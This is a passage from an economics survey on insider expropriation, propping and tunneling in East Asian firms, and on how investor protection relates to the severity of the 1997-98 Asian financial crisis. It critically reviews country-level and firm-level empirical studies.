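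Friedman and colleagues call the middle region the propping effect of debt, although in this example the insider still takes money, just less of it. Propping in the stricter sense, where he puts in his own money, begins only when R falls below 0.6, because the firm then could not pay its debt even if he took nothing. He would do this only if the firm's future were worth more to him than the 20 he could get by looting plus the money he had to put in, a total of about 29 at R = 0.55. The model can therefore explain why insiders put in their own money, but only if they still think the firm has a good future.

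The figure of 5 is also low for this model. In its simplest version, the firm starts every period with the same funds, so an insider who keeps it alive can always loot it next period for a net gain of 20. A continuation value of only 5 requires him to value a gain next period at no more than a quarter of the same gain today, perhaps because he expects to lose the firm anyway. An insider who discounts the next period by only 10 percent has a continuation value of at least 18 and would keep the firm alive until R fell to about 0.61 or lower. The paper is inconsistent about whether the insider receives all of the continuation value or only his share α; the numbers here are what he receives. In this model, then, an insider loots only if the return is disastrous or he places very little value on future gains from the firm.

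That fits Friedman and colleagues' finding that relatively few East Asian firms collapsed or lost everything to their owners during the crisis. Their example of how little creditors can recover under weak law is Russia after the August 1998 devaluation, where most bank and firm failures involved complete looting, and creditors and minority shareholders got nothing.

Foreign debt made looting more likely. If D rises from 60 to 70, the insider with a continuation value of 5 begins to loot at R = 0.875 instead of 0.75. The fall of the baht between July 1997 and September 1998 would have caused such a rise for a Thai firm with 28 percent of its payments due in dollars. At R = 0.8, this firm's owner would take 40, while the owner of a similar firm with only baht debt would take 25. The model gives a reason why dollar debt and weak law could do more harm together than either would alone.

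The model's least realistic assumption is that a firm that misses a payment ceases to exist. In several of the crisis countries, such a firm could carry on for years. Friedman and colleagues mention Thai bankruptcies that took up to ten years, and Thailand Petrochemical Industries, which still had no agreement with its creditors more than two years after it suspended repayments. An owner who can stop paying and stay in control has less to fear from default. If he keeps 3 of his 5 in future value after a default, only 2 is at stake, and he stops protecting the firm at R ≈ 0.83 instead of 0.75. Friedman and colleagues reply that a firm in default generally cannot borrow again, and that their reasoning holds as long as both the insider and the investors lose something. The effect still runs in the same direction, but the middle region becomes much narrower.

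### Owners who put money in

Several controlling families put money into troubled firms. In the summer of 1999, according to press reports that Friedman and colleagues cite, Lee Kun Hee, head of the Samsung group's controlling family, gave part of his personal wealth to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, which was nearly bankrupt. The Thai conglomerate CP Group sold its shares in a motorcycle maker and a brewery in China, a supermarket chain in Thailand and most of a discount-store business there, apparently to raise cash for its listed Thai companies. The group was too complicated for outsiders to trace exactly where the money went.

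The Salim group of Indonesia shows why such rescues are hard to classify. It sold private assets in the Netherlands to bail out listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines, which is clearly propping. It also used First Pacific, a listed company in Hong Kong, to put money into Indofood, a listed company in Indonesia. In June 1999 the *Asian Wall Street Journal* reported that First Pacific would buy 40 percent of Indofood for $650 million. Some of First Pacific's minority shareholders complained that the Salim family was expropriating them to save Indofood. If they were right, the purchase helped Indofood's outside shareholders at the expense of First Pacific's, which makes it both propping and tunneling.

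These cases show that insiders do not always turn against their firms in a crisis. They fit the repeated-game condition if the families had more to lose than to gain by abandoning the firm, and much of that potential loss may have been outside the firm they rescued. For example, lenders who lost money on Samsung Motors could have become less willing to lend to the rest of the group. The relevant continuation value may therefore be that of the whole business group, which is larger than any one firm's and less exposed to a shock in one industry or country.

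A handful of press reports cannot show how common propping was. Friedman and colleagues point out that where investor protection is weak, owners can hide the money they put into a firm as easily as the money they take out. Minority shareholders also have no reason to complain when the owner helps their firm, so propping causes few scandals. The public record therefore probably includes a larger share of the tunneling than of the propping.

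### What share prices reveal about propping

Friedman and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of propping in share prices. They reasoned that a pyramid makes it easier for an owner to move money into a firm as well as out of it. They predicted that debt would hurt firms in the crisis, but would hurt those in pyramids less, because investors would expect the owner to rescue them.

They tested this on 305 nonfinancial firms in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, using share returns in local currency from July 1997 to August 1998. In a regression on all the firms, the coefficient on the debt ratio is −0.46, and the coefficient on the interaction between debt and being in a pyramid is 0.22, with a t-statistic of 1.99. An extra 10 percentage points of debt was associated with a return about 4.6 points lower for a firm outside a pyramid and 2.4 points lower for a firm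 inside one.

The result has the predicted sign but is fragile. Its t-statistic of 1.99 barely passes the usual 5 percent threshold, and Friedman and colleagues mention the regression without printing it in full. When they estimate the two groups separately and allow for firm size, the debt coefficient is −0.44 for the 184 firms outside pyramids and −0.19 for the 121 inside them. The difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, which falls short of the threshold. In both groups, more debt was associated with larger losses. The pooled regression also shows a negative effect of being in a pyramid, so a pyramid firm with little debt did worse than a comparable firm outside one. Investors may have expected both tunneling and propping from the same owners.

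A smaller penalty for debt could have other causes. Pyramid firms may have had less dollar debt, and the regressions control for industry, country and in some cases size, but not for the currency of the debt. Affiliated companies may have guaranteed the pyramid firms' loans, which would pass the cost to the affiliates' shareholders. Investors may also have expected the government to rescue the larger groups. Any of these would make debt less dangerous without a family spending its own money.

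Borrowing before the crisis gives the theory some indirect support. If debt persuades investors that the owner will rescue the firm, badly governed firms should rely on it more. Among 447 firms in emerging markets, those rated 10 points higher for governance on a 100-point scale had debt ratios about 2.3 percentage points lower. In nine Asian economies, pyramid firms had debt ratios about 2 percentage points higher than other firms. But Friedman and colleagues are not confident that these estimates isolate the effect of governance, and the pattern largely disappears in Western Europe. They also suggest that part of the pattern may arise because diversified firms have steadier revenues and can therefore borrow more.

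Share returns up to August 1998 can reflect only what investors expected by then. Lee's gift to Samsung Motors and the Indofood purchase both came in the summer of 1999, so they could have affected the returns in this test only if investors expected them a year in advance.

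## Investor protection and the fall of currencies and stock markets across countries

If insiders expropriate more when returns fall, a shock that reaches many countries at once should do the most damage where the law makes expropriation easiest. The one-period model predicts this for share prices, and also for currencies if foreigners respond by withdrawing their money. Johnson and colleagues tested this in the emerging markets that were open to foreign capital in 1997-98. They found that measures of corporate governance, above all the effectiveness of protection for minority shareholders, explained the falls in currencies and share prices better than the standard macroeconomic measures did.

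### The country comparison

The sample was small. Francis (2003), in *Governance and Financial Fragility*, counts 23 emerging economies. A regression that compares countries in this way has the general form

fall in currency or share prices = a + b × investor protection + c × macroeconomic measure + unexplained part

If governance matters, b is negative, meaning that stronger protection goes with a smaller fall. Macroeconomic measures include the current-account balance, the government's budget, foreign debt and dollar reserves. One set of variables explains the falls better than another if it accounts for a larger share of the differences between countries.

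In a sample of only 23 countries, five variables unrelated to the crisis would on average explain 23 percent of the variation by chance, so it means little if one set of variables explains modestly more than another. Johnson and Shleifer (2004), in *Privatization and Corporate Governance*, make a more cautious claim than the original article did, and one that is easier to defend. They call governance at least as convincing an explanation as the usual macroeconomic ones.

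Stock market losses measured in dollars also include the fall of the currency, so a finding that governance predicts both declines partly counts the same result twice. For example, an American who held Korean shares between 19 November and 24 December 1997 lost at least 65 percent, mostly because the won fell.

The choice of depreciation measure also matters. By the end of September 1998, the rupiah had lost about twice as much of its dollar value as the baht. Measured by the rise in the price of a dollar, which was 354 percent in rupiah and 60 percent in baht, Indonesia's depreciation was about six times as large as Thailand's. A regression using the second measure would depend far more on Indonesia.

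### Scoring a country's law

The best-known measure of shareholder rights comes from a 1998 study of 49 countries by La Porta and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues cite. As Johnson and Shleifer describe it, a country earns one point for each of six protections:

- Shareholders can vote by mail.
- They remain free to trade their shares in the run-up to a shareholder meeting.
- A voting rule helps a minority elect at least one director.
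- Shareholders who feel oppressed by the board can sue or get relief in some other way.
- Existing shareholders have first claim on new shares.
- A fairly small stake is enough to call an extraordinary meeting.

No country scored more than 5. Countries with English-style common law averaged 4, and those with French-style civil law 2.33.

The six-point score counts each right equally, whether or not it would stop an insider, so a country can reach 3 points in twenty different ways. Voting by mail would not have helped the minority shareholder who objected to the Peronnet family's warehouse lease, but an effective right to sue might have. The score also covers only company law and leaves out securities law. Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer compared Poland with the Czech Republic, where managers stripped many newly privatised firms, and found that the Polish company code protected investors somewhat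 better. The more important difference was in how the two countries designed and applied their securities law.

Legal rights also depend on courts to enforce them. La Porta and colleagues therefore used ratings of how well the judicial system works, on which common-law countries averaged 8.15 out of 10 and French-law countries 6.56. Such ratings usually record the opinions of analysts or business people, who may be influenced by how well a country's economy is doing or by scandals that have little to do with shareholder suits. The count of legal rights is less open to this objection. It is also unrelated to a country's level of economic development, so it does not simply pick out the richer countries.

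Reverse causation is a smaller problem here than in studies of ownership, because Indonesia's company code was not a result of the crisis and most countries acquired their legal tradition long before 1997. But civil-law countries also tend to have more corruption and less effective administration, as Johnson and Shleifer note. A country's legal origin may therefore predict how far its currency and stock market fell for reasons unrelated to how well it protects minority shareholders.

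### What so few countries can establish

Wei and Wu (2002), in *Negative Alchemy*, consider the available indicators of public governance too highly correlated for anyone to separate their effects yet. If two indices with a correlation of 0.9 both enter a regression, the standard error on each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With 23 countries, even a single index needs a correlation of roughly 0.41 with the outcome to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. A researcher can therefore learn that markets fell further in badly governed countries, but can hardly tell whether shareholder rights, honest officials or competent courts made the difference.

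A few extreme cases can also determine the result. *Corporate Governance, Competition, and Finance* (Glen and Singh, 2005) reproduces Claessens, Djankov and Lang's figures for the share of each country's listed corporate wealth that the fifteen richest families controlled in 1996. The table lists these shares beside the currency falls given earlier.

| Country | Fall in currency | Top 15 families, share of listed company value | Top 15 families' holdings as a share of GDP |
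|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 78% | 61.7% | 21.5% |
| Philippines | 40% | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Thailand | 37% | 53.3% | 39.3% |
| Korea | 35% | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Malaysia | 32% | 28.3% | 76.2% |

Without exception across the five countries, the larger the share of listed value the top families controlled, the further the currency fell. A straight line fitted to the data implies that an extra 10 percentage points of family control went with a further fall of about 10 points. Without Indonesia, the relationship has the same direction, but the further fall is only 2.5 points. Three-quarters of the effect therefore came from Indonesia, which also went through a change of president and a political breakdown in 1998.

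The relationship reverses when GDP is the denominator, mainly because Malaysia had a very large stock market for its size. Glen and Singh conclude from the same figures that there is no robust association between concentrated family control and crisis. They group the Philippines with the countries that escaped the crisis, although the peso fell further than the won. Moving it to the crisis group widens the gap in the share of listed value, from 45 against 28 percent to 47 against 22, but leaves the two groups about level on the GDP measure. Glen and Singh prefer GDP because they want to measure the families' political influence, and it may be the better choice for that purpose. Neither measure shows how well the law protected outside shareholders. With so few countries, the result can depend heavily on how one country is classified or which denominator is used.

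Another difficulty is that exchange rates and share indexes do not measure how much insiders took. In the numerical example of the one-period model, outsiders' losses were only 3.4 percentage points larger under weak law than under stronger law, while the currency declines in the table differ by up to 46 points. Share prices and currencies are not directly comparable, but the size of the gap suggests that if governance explains most of the differences between countries, it did so largely through something other than the gradual increase in diversion that the model describes. One possibility is looting at the point of default, and several rival accounts of the crisis offer others.

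### Panic

Kearney (1999) frames the debate over the causes of the crisis as whether weaknesses in the Asian economies eventually led foreign investors and lenders to withdraw or the international financial markets failed. In two 1998 papers, Steven Radelet and Jeffrey Sachs made the best-known case for market failure, arguing that a panic among creditors caused much of the damage.

A panic can occur without any change in the economy itself. Suppose a country's banks and firms owe ten foreign lenders $10 each this year, and the central bank holds $60. If all the lenders renew their loans, nobody loses anything. If each expects the others to demand repayment, each wants to be among the first six, because the dollars run out after that. Either expectation can bring about the outcome the lenders expect. The country is vulnerable because its short-term foreign debt exceeds its reserves. Wei and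 Wu list a high ratio of such debt to reserves among the warning signs identified in research on currency crises.

A panic among lenders does not by itself explain why currencies and stock markets fell further in countries with weaker investor protection, and this is the strongest reply that supporters of the governance account can make. But frightened lenders may withdraw first from the countries where they least trust the courts to get their money back. Governance would then predict the size of the fall even if insiders took no more than before.

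In Francis's model, an entrepreneur with a worthwhile project needs a lender. Both gain if both commit, but neither will commit if he expects the other to hold back. If property rights are well enforced, the project goes ahead. If they can't be enforced, any surplus is lost in a scramble and nobody lends. If they are weakly enforced, either outcome can occur, depending on what each side expects. In the full version, firms borrow against land, and a small shock can lower the land's value, which reduces lending and lowers the land's value further. For some parameter values, lending drops suddenly and does not easily recover after the shock has passed.

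In this model, weak governance makes a panic possible. This removes much of the conflict between the panic and expropriation accounts, but it weakens the expropriation account, because lenders' fear of not being repaid is enough to produce the collapse. Higher diversion during the crisis would be an additional effect.

### Weaknesses that the usual measures missed

In *What caused the Asian currency and financial crisis?* (1999), Giancarlo Corsetti, Paolo Pesenti and Nouriel Roubini instead blamed weak fundamentals, among them external deficits and bad loans that lenders had made expecting governments to cover the losses. This expectation encourages banks to lend, and firms to borrow, more than the projects justify.

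These weaknesses were hard to see in advance. According to *Recent Bailouts and Reform of the International Monetary Fund*, Karin Lissakers, one of the IMF's 24 executive directors, said at a conference in October 1998 that Asia's macroeconomic fundamentals had looked strong "by conventional definition". If the important weaknesses were bad loans and unwritten guarantees, conventional measures would have predicted the falls badly even if weak fundamentals caused them. A governance index might then do better simply because badly governed countries had more hidden bad loans. The index in the country study predicted the falls better than standard macroeconomic measures, but that does not rule out these hidden weaknesses as the cause.

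Company profits can partly reveal these hidden weaknesses. Glen and Singh compare inflation-adjusted returns on assets in listed firms and find very little difference between crisis and non-crisis countries before 1997. They report 1996 medians of 0.9 percent for the crisis countries and 1.7 percent for the others. But the 1.7 percent figure does not match their own country data. The median for the six non-crisis economies (Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong, India, the Philippines and Taiwan) rose from about 1.6 percent in 1994 to 3.3 percent in 1996. Over the same period, the median for Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia and Thailand fell from 1.5 percent to 0.9 percent. On these numbers, firms in the crisis countries were already earning less on their assets before the crisis, and the gap was growing.

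Median returns on shareholders' equity, however, were close in 1996, at 7.5 and 8.1 percent. Heavier borrowing could explain why the two measures differ, because a firm that funds more of its assets with debt can earn a good return for shareholders from poor assets, as long as it can pay the interest. I would therefore give the fundamentals explanation more weight than Glen and Singh do. The one-period model also predicts more diversion when returns are low, so the same figures are compatible with both explanations.

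### Foreign money in relationship-based systems

In *Which Capitalism?* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales begin with how Asian firms raised money. In a relationship-based system, a bank lends to a firm because it has dealt with the owners for years, has some hold over them, and expects to keep doing business with them. The system can work well where contracts are hard to enforce, because the bank does not need good courts or detailed accounts, but it gives outsiders little information about which firms deserve money.

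Foreign lenders entering a country with weak legal protection lack local relationships and can't rely on the courts. They can protect themselves by making short-term loans, which let them leave at the first sign of trouble, but a crisis follows when many leave at once. On this account, weak law leads to sharp falls in currencies and stock markets because it shortens the loans, even if insiders behave no differently than before. This also explains why a system that had served its members for decades became dangerous only after foreign money had entered on a large scale.

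Wei and Wu make a related argument that corruption, a word they use loosely for poor public governance, should discourage direct investment more than bank loans. In direct investment, the foreigner takes control of a business. A foreign company that builds a factory has to deal with local officials repeatedly over permits, taxes and inspections, and officials can raise their demands once the factory is built because the company can't easily leave. A foreign bank has fewer dealings with officials and less to lose from each. Banks can also hope that the IMF and the rich countries will rescue them in a crisis, as happened in Mexico, whereas nobody has organised a comparable rescue for owners of extorted factories.

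Corruption may greatly reduce direct investment. In earlier research, Wei estimated that a rise in corruption from Singapore's level to Mexico's would reduce direct investment as much as a 50-percentage-point increase in the corporate tax rate. Wei and Wu illustrate the resulting mix of bank loans and direct investment with four countries' inflows for 1994-96. For each dollar of direct investment, New Zealand received 11 cents in bank loans, Singapore 44 cents, Uruguay $1.77 and Thailand $5.77. Wei and Wu present these only as examples, and New Zealand and Singapore differ from the other two countries in many ways besides corruption.

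Whether bank loans are the more volatile type of capital flow depends on the measure. The table shows Wei and Wu's figures for 1980-96, first as the standard deviation of each flow in percent of GDP, then as the standard deviation divided by the flow's average.

| Country | Direct investment, % of GDP | Bank loans, % of GDP | Direct investment, relative to its average | Bank loans, relative to their average |
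|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Korea | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 2.04 |
| Malaysia | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.49 | 4.40 |
| Philippines | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Thailand | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Bank loans swung more widely than direct investment, relative to GDP, in all five countries. But in Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, loans were hardly less stable for their size, and swung more mainly because they were larger. The argument still holds, because the effect on the exchange rate depends on the total amount that can leave. But it depends less on bank lending being inherently unstable than on corrupt countries having borrowed heavily from banks. The figures stop before the crisis, and Wei and Wu report that adding 1997-98 would make the differences larger.

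Wei and Wu offer this as a link between crony capitalism and panic, which other economists usually treat as rival explanations. It also competes with the expropriation account, because it attributes the currency's fall to bad government without any role for controlling shareholders. In principle, the kind of investment foreigners make could distinguish the two. Corruption deters investors who want control, whereas fear of insiders should encourage foreigners to take control, because buying a whole firm protects them from expropriation by its insiders. A country with clean officials but weak shareholder rights should therefore attract relatively more direct investment, and one with corrupt officials but strong shareholder rights should attract relatively more loans. If the governance indicators overlap as much as Wei and Wu believe, there may be too few such countries to test this.

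Adding the mix of foreign capital to the country regression would not settle the matter either. If the governance coefficient shrank, governance probably had part of its effect by influencing the kind of foreign capital a country attracted. Governance would still have been the cause, but increased expropriation would explain less of the fall in currencies and stock markets.

### The countries that escaped

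Glen and Singh reject the governance account altogether. They argue mainly against a thesis they attribute to Alan Greenspan, Larry Summers and the IMF. The thesis is that cosy ties between firms, banks and governments gave Asian companies easy credit and no discipline, so the companies invested too much, returns fell and confidence collapsed. Glen and Singh list Johnson and colleagues' study as broadly supporting this thesis.

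Glen and Singh's most effective objection concerns timing. Corporate governance in the crisis countries was much the same in the mid-1990s as during the previous three decades of exceptional growth, so it is hard to see why it should have caused a collapse in 1997. Financial liberalisation was more recent. The governments of Korea and Thailand had stopped coordinating private investment and let firms borrow abroad. Glen and Singh also point to China and India, which still restricted capital movements and had no crisis. India's economic fundamentals were worse than those of the crisis countries, and its firms had more debt relative to equity than Thai or Indonesian firms. Family control alone does not seem to ruin an economy, since the Wallenberg family is believed to control 60 percent of Sweden's industrial assets.

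These objections weaken the overinvestment thesis more than the expropriation account. Johnson and colleagues studied emerging markets open to capital flows, so two countries that had capital controls and escaped the crisis are not counterexamples. Their theory also predicts a long record of good treatment of shareholders during a boom. Johnson and Shleifer add that insiders can expropriate shareholders for a few years and then return to the capital markets. If investors forgive insiders in this way, the future gains that were supposed to restrain them are worth less than they appear.

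Sweden is also a weak counterexample, because a family can control much of a country's industry and still face courts that would stop it from taking what belongs to other investors. The objections do show that weak protection was not enough on its own. Something had to start the fall, and open capital accounts had to let the money out. The governance account is most plausible as an explanation of how far currencies and stock markets fell once foreign lenders had begun to leave. Its supporters need to show that the countries in the sample with weaker protection had not also opened their capital accounts faster or taken on more short-term debt.

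### Later tests

Several economists have since looked beyond 1997-98. Johnson and Shleifer report that Pivovarsky and Thaicharoen found larger exchange-rate crises in countries with weaker institutions over some forty years, and that Thaicharoen found larger swings in output in such countries. These results make it less likely that the Asian pattern was an accident of one episode. However, they concern institutions in general, and many things besides expropriation by insiders can make output unstable in a badly governed country.

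Francis used data from 1984 to 2001 on more than 90 rich and poor countries, about four times as many as in the original study. To get figures for so many, he replaced currencies and share prices with two other outcomes, the likelihood of a banking crisis and the volatility of investment. Countries with better legal systems were less likely to have a banking crisis and had less volatile investment. The same was true of countries with competent bureaucracies, political competition and limits on executive power. Banking crises were more likely in countries with institutions that increased government control.

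The larger sample resolves most of the small-sample problem, but the finding is too broad to support the expropriation account specifically. Free elections do not prevent a family from selling its listed firm's land to itself, though they might help indirectly if accountable governments enforce company law more evenly. They might equally work through public spending, bank supervision or lending to political friends. Banking crises also hurt depositors, lenders and taxpayers first, so they provide little evidence about minority shareholders.

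Investor protection may itself change during a crisis, and a score taken beforehand cannot capture that change. Johnson and Shleifer note that governments may promise to protect investors but then prefer to protect entrepreneurs in a sharp downturn. They give Malaysia as a possible example. In the one-period model, this would be a rise in k, the ease of diversion. Yearly measures of governance could in principle detect this change within a country, but researchers would still have to separate a decline in enforcement from everything else that went wrong in the same year, including the raters' loss of confidence.

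Firms in the same country share its courts, exchange-rate policy, reserves and frightened foreign lenders. If, within a country, share prices fell further at firms whose owners had more opportunity to expropriate, none of these national conditions could explain the difference by itself.

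## Which firms lost most during the crisis

When a Thai firm's shares fell in 1998, part of the loss was common to the whole Thai market. To isolate the rest, researchers compare each firm with others in the same country, usually with an equation of this form:

share return = country effect + b × governance measure + c × other traits + unexplained part

The country effect is a separate number for each country that captures whatever hit all of its firms equally, including frightened lenders, weak courts and low dollar reserves. If every Thai share had lost 60 percent and every Malaysian share 40 percent, b would be zero, even if Thai law was much weaker. The equation shows an effect of governance only if badly governed firms fell further than well-governed firms in the same country.

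A national shock can still affect firms differently. The fall of the baht, for example, hurt firms that owed dollars and helped exporters. The country effect removes the shock's average effect on a country's firms but not the differences between them. If badly governed firms also tended to owe more dollars, b would include the effect of that debt.

Hanazaki and Liu (2003), in *The Asian Crisis and Corporate Governance*, tracked company profits in the five crisis countries from 1994 to 2000. Profits generally fell after 1997, and the spread in profits between firms widened, especially in Indonesia, Thailand and Korea. The spread widened less in Malaysia, and in the Philippines it widened only relative to average profits, which had fallen.

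### Disclosure, outside owners and a single business

Mitton (2002), in *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance*, studied the share returns of 398 firms in the same five countries during 1997-98. Returns were significantly higher for firms that disclosed more, had outside shareholders with larger stakes, and kept to one line of business. Mitton took two things as signs of good disclosure, an audit by one of the Big Six international accounting firms and American depositary receipts, which are certificates that let investors trade a foreign firm's shares in the United States. He concludes that individual firms have some power to prevent expropriation where the law does not.

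Besides disclosure, an American listing can give a firm access to foreign capital. Claessens and Fan describe research by Lins and colleagues that found firms from emerging markets relied less on their own cash for investment after listing in the United States. When local banks stopped lending in 1997, such firms may have done better because they could still raise money abroad, even if their insiders were no more honest than those at other firms.

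Mitton's finding that share prices fell less at firms with large international auditors is harder to dismiss. Fan and Wong, whose work Claessens and Fan describe, found that Asian firms were more likely to hire such an auditor when their ownership structure gave outsiders more to worry about. If so, many of the firms with these auditors had a high risk of expropriation, which should have made their share prices fall further.

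Claessens and Fan cite three studies of the crisis, including Mitton's, that found diversified firms did worse than others, even though a group with several businesses can move cash to the one that needs it when banks will not lend. Expropriation is one possible reason, because outsiders cannot easily follow transfers between divisions, but poor management of too many businesses is another. Lins and Servaes offer some evidence for expropriation from seven emerging markets. Diversified firms there traded at a discount of about 7 percent, but only if they belonged to an industrial group or their managers owned between 10 and 30 percent. The discount was largest where managers' control rights far exceeded their cash-flow rights. If poor management were the only cause, other diversified firms should have traded at a discount too.

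### Control without matching ownership

In *Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, And Firm Value*, Michael Lemmon and Karl Lins studied the gap between control and cash-flow rights at 800 firms in eight East Asian countries. Where managers had high control rights and had separated them from their cash-flow rights, crisis-period share returns were 10 to 20 percentage points lower than at other firms. A 2001 draft of the paper puts the shortfall at about 9 percent a year, or roughly 10.5 percent over the fourteen months from July 1997 to August 1998, which is close to the bottom of the published range.

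The draft also finds that, before the crisis, the performance of firms with a gap between the two kinds of rights changed no differently from that of other firms. Investors had already marked down such firms by the end of 1996, but the discount was not growing. Permanently bad management therefore cannot easily explain their steeper fall during the crisis, since its effects should have shown up earlier. This comparison is less useful for ruling out debt as the explanation, because debt can do little harm in good years and a great deal when interest rates jump and the currency falls.

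According to Hanazaki and Liu, a 2001 version of Mitton's study found no significant effect of the same gap between votes and claims on profits. The two findings may be compatible. Lemmon and Lins single out firms whose managers have both many votes and a smaller claim on profits. A test that treats every gap alike could miss an effect confined to those firms. Lemmon and Lins's sample also includes three more countries than Mitton's. Still, the evidence is weaker if the effect appears only under some reasonable definitions of the risky group.

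A shortfall of 10 to 20 points is also too large for the one-period model to explain. In the earlier example, outside shareholders lost 39.7 percent when R fell from 1.2 to 0.8 in a firm whose family owned half of it directly. For outside shareholders in a pyramid firm with a 25 percent family claim to lose 10 points more, k would have to be about 90 instead of 40, and the family would be taking 63 of the firm's 100 even in the good year. The model cannot produce a 20-point difference, since even the maximum k gives only 16. Either some insiders looted their firms outright, or investors feared that they would, or these firms differed in some other way that mattered in the crisis.

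### Korean firms

Baek, Kang and Park (2004), in *Corporate governance and firm value*, examined Korean firms during the 1997 crisis. These firms all faced the same courts, currency and central bank, so differences between countries cannot explain why some lost more than others. Share values fell less where foreign investors unconnected to the firm held larger stakes, where disclosure was better, and where the firm had other sources of outside finance. They fell more in chaebol firms with concentrated family ownership, in firms where the controlling shareholder's voting rights exceeded his cash-flow rights, and in firms that had borrowed more from their main bank.

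The result for excess votes contrasts with that of Claessens and colleagues, who found no significant discount for them in Korea at the end of 1996. Korean investors may have ignored excess votes while profits were growing and started discounting shares for them only in the crisis. That would fit the claim that the danger of expropriation rises in bad times, though investors could also have been slow to notice a danger that already existed.

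The result for family ownership fits the one-period model, in which diversion rises more when returns fall if the family has a larger stake. It is hard to reconcile with the usual view that a family with a larger stake looks after its firm better.

Foreign ownership is a poor test of governance, because foreign investors choose which firms to buy shares in. Claessens and Fan raise the possibility that foreign institutions picked good performers and cared little about improving how firms were run. If they favoured exporters or firms with little debt, their holdings would have lost less value even if they did nothing to influence management.

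The bank result may have more to do with credit than with governance. Claessens and Fan describe a study by Bae and colleagues, which found that bad news about Korean banks in 1997 and 1998 also lowered the value of the firms that borrowed from them. A firm that depended on one troubled bank could lose its credit even if its owner had done nothing wrong, while firms with other sources of finance were safer.

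### Profits instead of share prices

Hanazaki and Liu used reported profits instead of share prices, which reflect expectations and can fall just because investors are afraid. Their measures were return on assets, return on equity and profit margin on sales. They estimated the effect of each governance measure separately for each country and let it vary from year to year.

Before the crisis, the traits later associated with poor results did little visible harm. In 1994, firms whose largest shareholder held more votes were more profitable in Korea, Thailand and Malaysia. After 1997, almost every estimate of this relationship was lower. Among firms where votes exceeded cash-flow rights, a wider gap was associated with a lower return on assets in all five countries after 1997, though in Korea it had no significant effect on the return on equity or the profit margin. Firms with more lines of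 business also did worse in every country from around 1997, and for most of these measures the damage lasted until 2000.

The sample makes these results hard to interpret. Hanazaki and Liu kept only firms with complete data from 1994 to 2000, and removed those with extreme values in any year. This left 564 of 2,014 firms in the sample for return on assets, including only 136 of 775 in Korea. A firm that went bankrupt after its owner looted it in 1998 would have been excluded. The study therefore describes firms that survived the crisis without extreme results, and probably misses the worst cases of expropriation.

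Their equation also includes only one governance measure at a time, with controls for the firm's size and industry. If diversified firms borrowed more, the estimate for diversification includes some of the effect of borrowing. Hanazaki and Liu tested debt separately and found that firms with more debt had lower profits in most estimates after 1997. In Thailand in 1994, however, firms with more debt were more profitable.

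Hanazaki and Liu suggest that banks had failed to monitor their borrowers and may have lent to firms in the same family's group. They argue that a firm's debt does not directly affect its return on assets, because the measure uses profit before tax. But firms normally deduct interest before calculating that profit. At the average Thai firm in the sample, whose debt equaled 57 percent of its assets, a rise of 10 percentage points in the interest rate on all its debt would lower the return on assets by 5.7 points. Higher interest rates and the falling currency are therefore enough to explain the debt result. Hanazaki and Liu leave open whether bad governance helped cause the crisis or the crisis exposed it.

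### Family control under strong and weak law

If insiders take more where the law is weaker, the same ownership structure should do more damage in Indonesia than in Singapore. Peng and Jiang (2009), in *Institutions Behind Family Ownership and Control in Large Firms*, tested this on 634 family firms in seven economies. They scored each economy's law by averaging ratings of its courts, the rule of law and corruption, with 10 as the best score. They controlled for debt, market risk, firm age, industry and several other traits.

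On average, family ownership, family chief executives and pyramids each had no statistically significant effect on share returns in 1998. The estimate for pyramids is −11.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.5. Peng and Jiang then let the effects of pyramids and family chief executives vary with the quality of the law. The table shows the effects on returns that their two equations imply for each economy, in percentage points.

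| Economy | Legal score | Being in a pyramid | Having a family chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8.93 | +5 | +24 |
| Hong Kong | 8.91 | +5 | +24 |
| Malaysia | 7.72 | −5 | +6 |
| Taiwan | 7.37 | −8 | +1 |
| Korea | 5.55 | −23 | −27 |
| Thailand | 4.89 | −28 | −37 |
| Indonesia | 2.88 | −45 | −67 |

The expropriation account predicts this pattern, which links the firm-level evidence to the country-level evidence. The pattern may also explain why studies that average over the whole region can reach different results, since a sample with more firms from Singapore and Hong Kong would show less harm from family control.

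The numbers are less reliable. Each column comes from a straight line fitted across all seven economies, so the figure for Indonesia is not estimated from Indonesian firms alone. Both slopes are only modestly above the usual threshold for significance, with t-statistics of 2.0 for pyramids and 2.2 for chief executives. The sample has 634 firms, but the legal score takes only seven values, so the estimates share much of the country study's small-sample problem. Anything else that made families or pyramids more harmful in Indonesia and Thailand would produce the same slope.

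A more serious weakness is that Peng and Jiang measured returns from 1 January to 31 December 1998, which leaves out the first six months of the crisis and includes the start of the recovery. The average firm in their sample gained 8 percent over the year. They predicted that riskier firms would fall further, but those firms did better, as one would expect in a year when prices rose. Their results therefore mix the effects of the fall and the early rebound.

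### Risk, political favours and debt

Some businesses are more exposed to a recession than others. A property developer, for example, is likely to lose more than a food producer, whoever controls it. Adjusting for industry removes part of this difference, and the 2001 draft by Lemmon and Lins adds proxies for the risk of each firm. Peng and Jiang control for beta, which measures how strongly a firm's shares usually move with the market. But they estimate it from only twelve monthly returns per firm, all from 1996, so the estimate is noisy and the control probably removes only some of the difference in risk.

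Political connections could also produce large losses without any expropriation. *Cronyism and capital controls* (Johnson and Mitton, 2002) estimates that politically connected firms in Malaysia lost about $60 billion in market value between July 1997 and August 1998. It attributes roughly 9 percent of this, or $5.4 billion, to a fall in the subsidies investors expected from the government. A country effect cannot control for this loss, because only some firms in the country had connections. If connected firms were also more likely to have a dominant family, a study without data on political connections would wrongly attribute part of the loss to family control.

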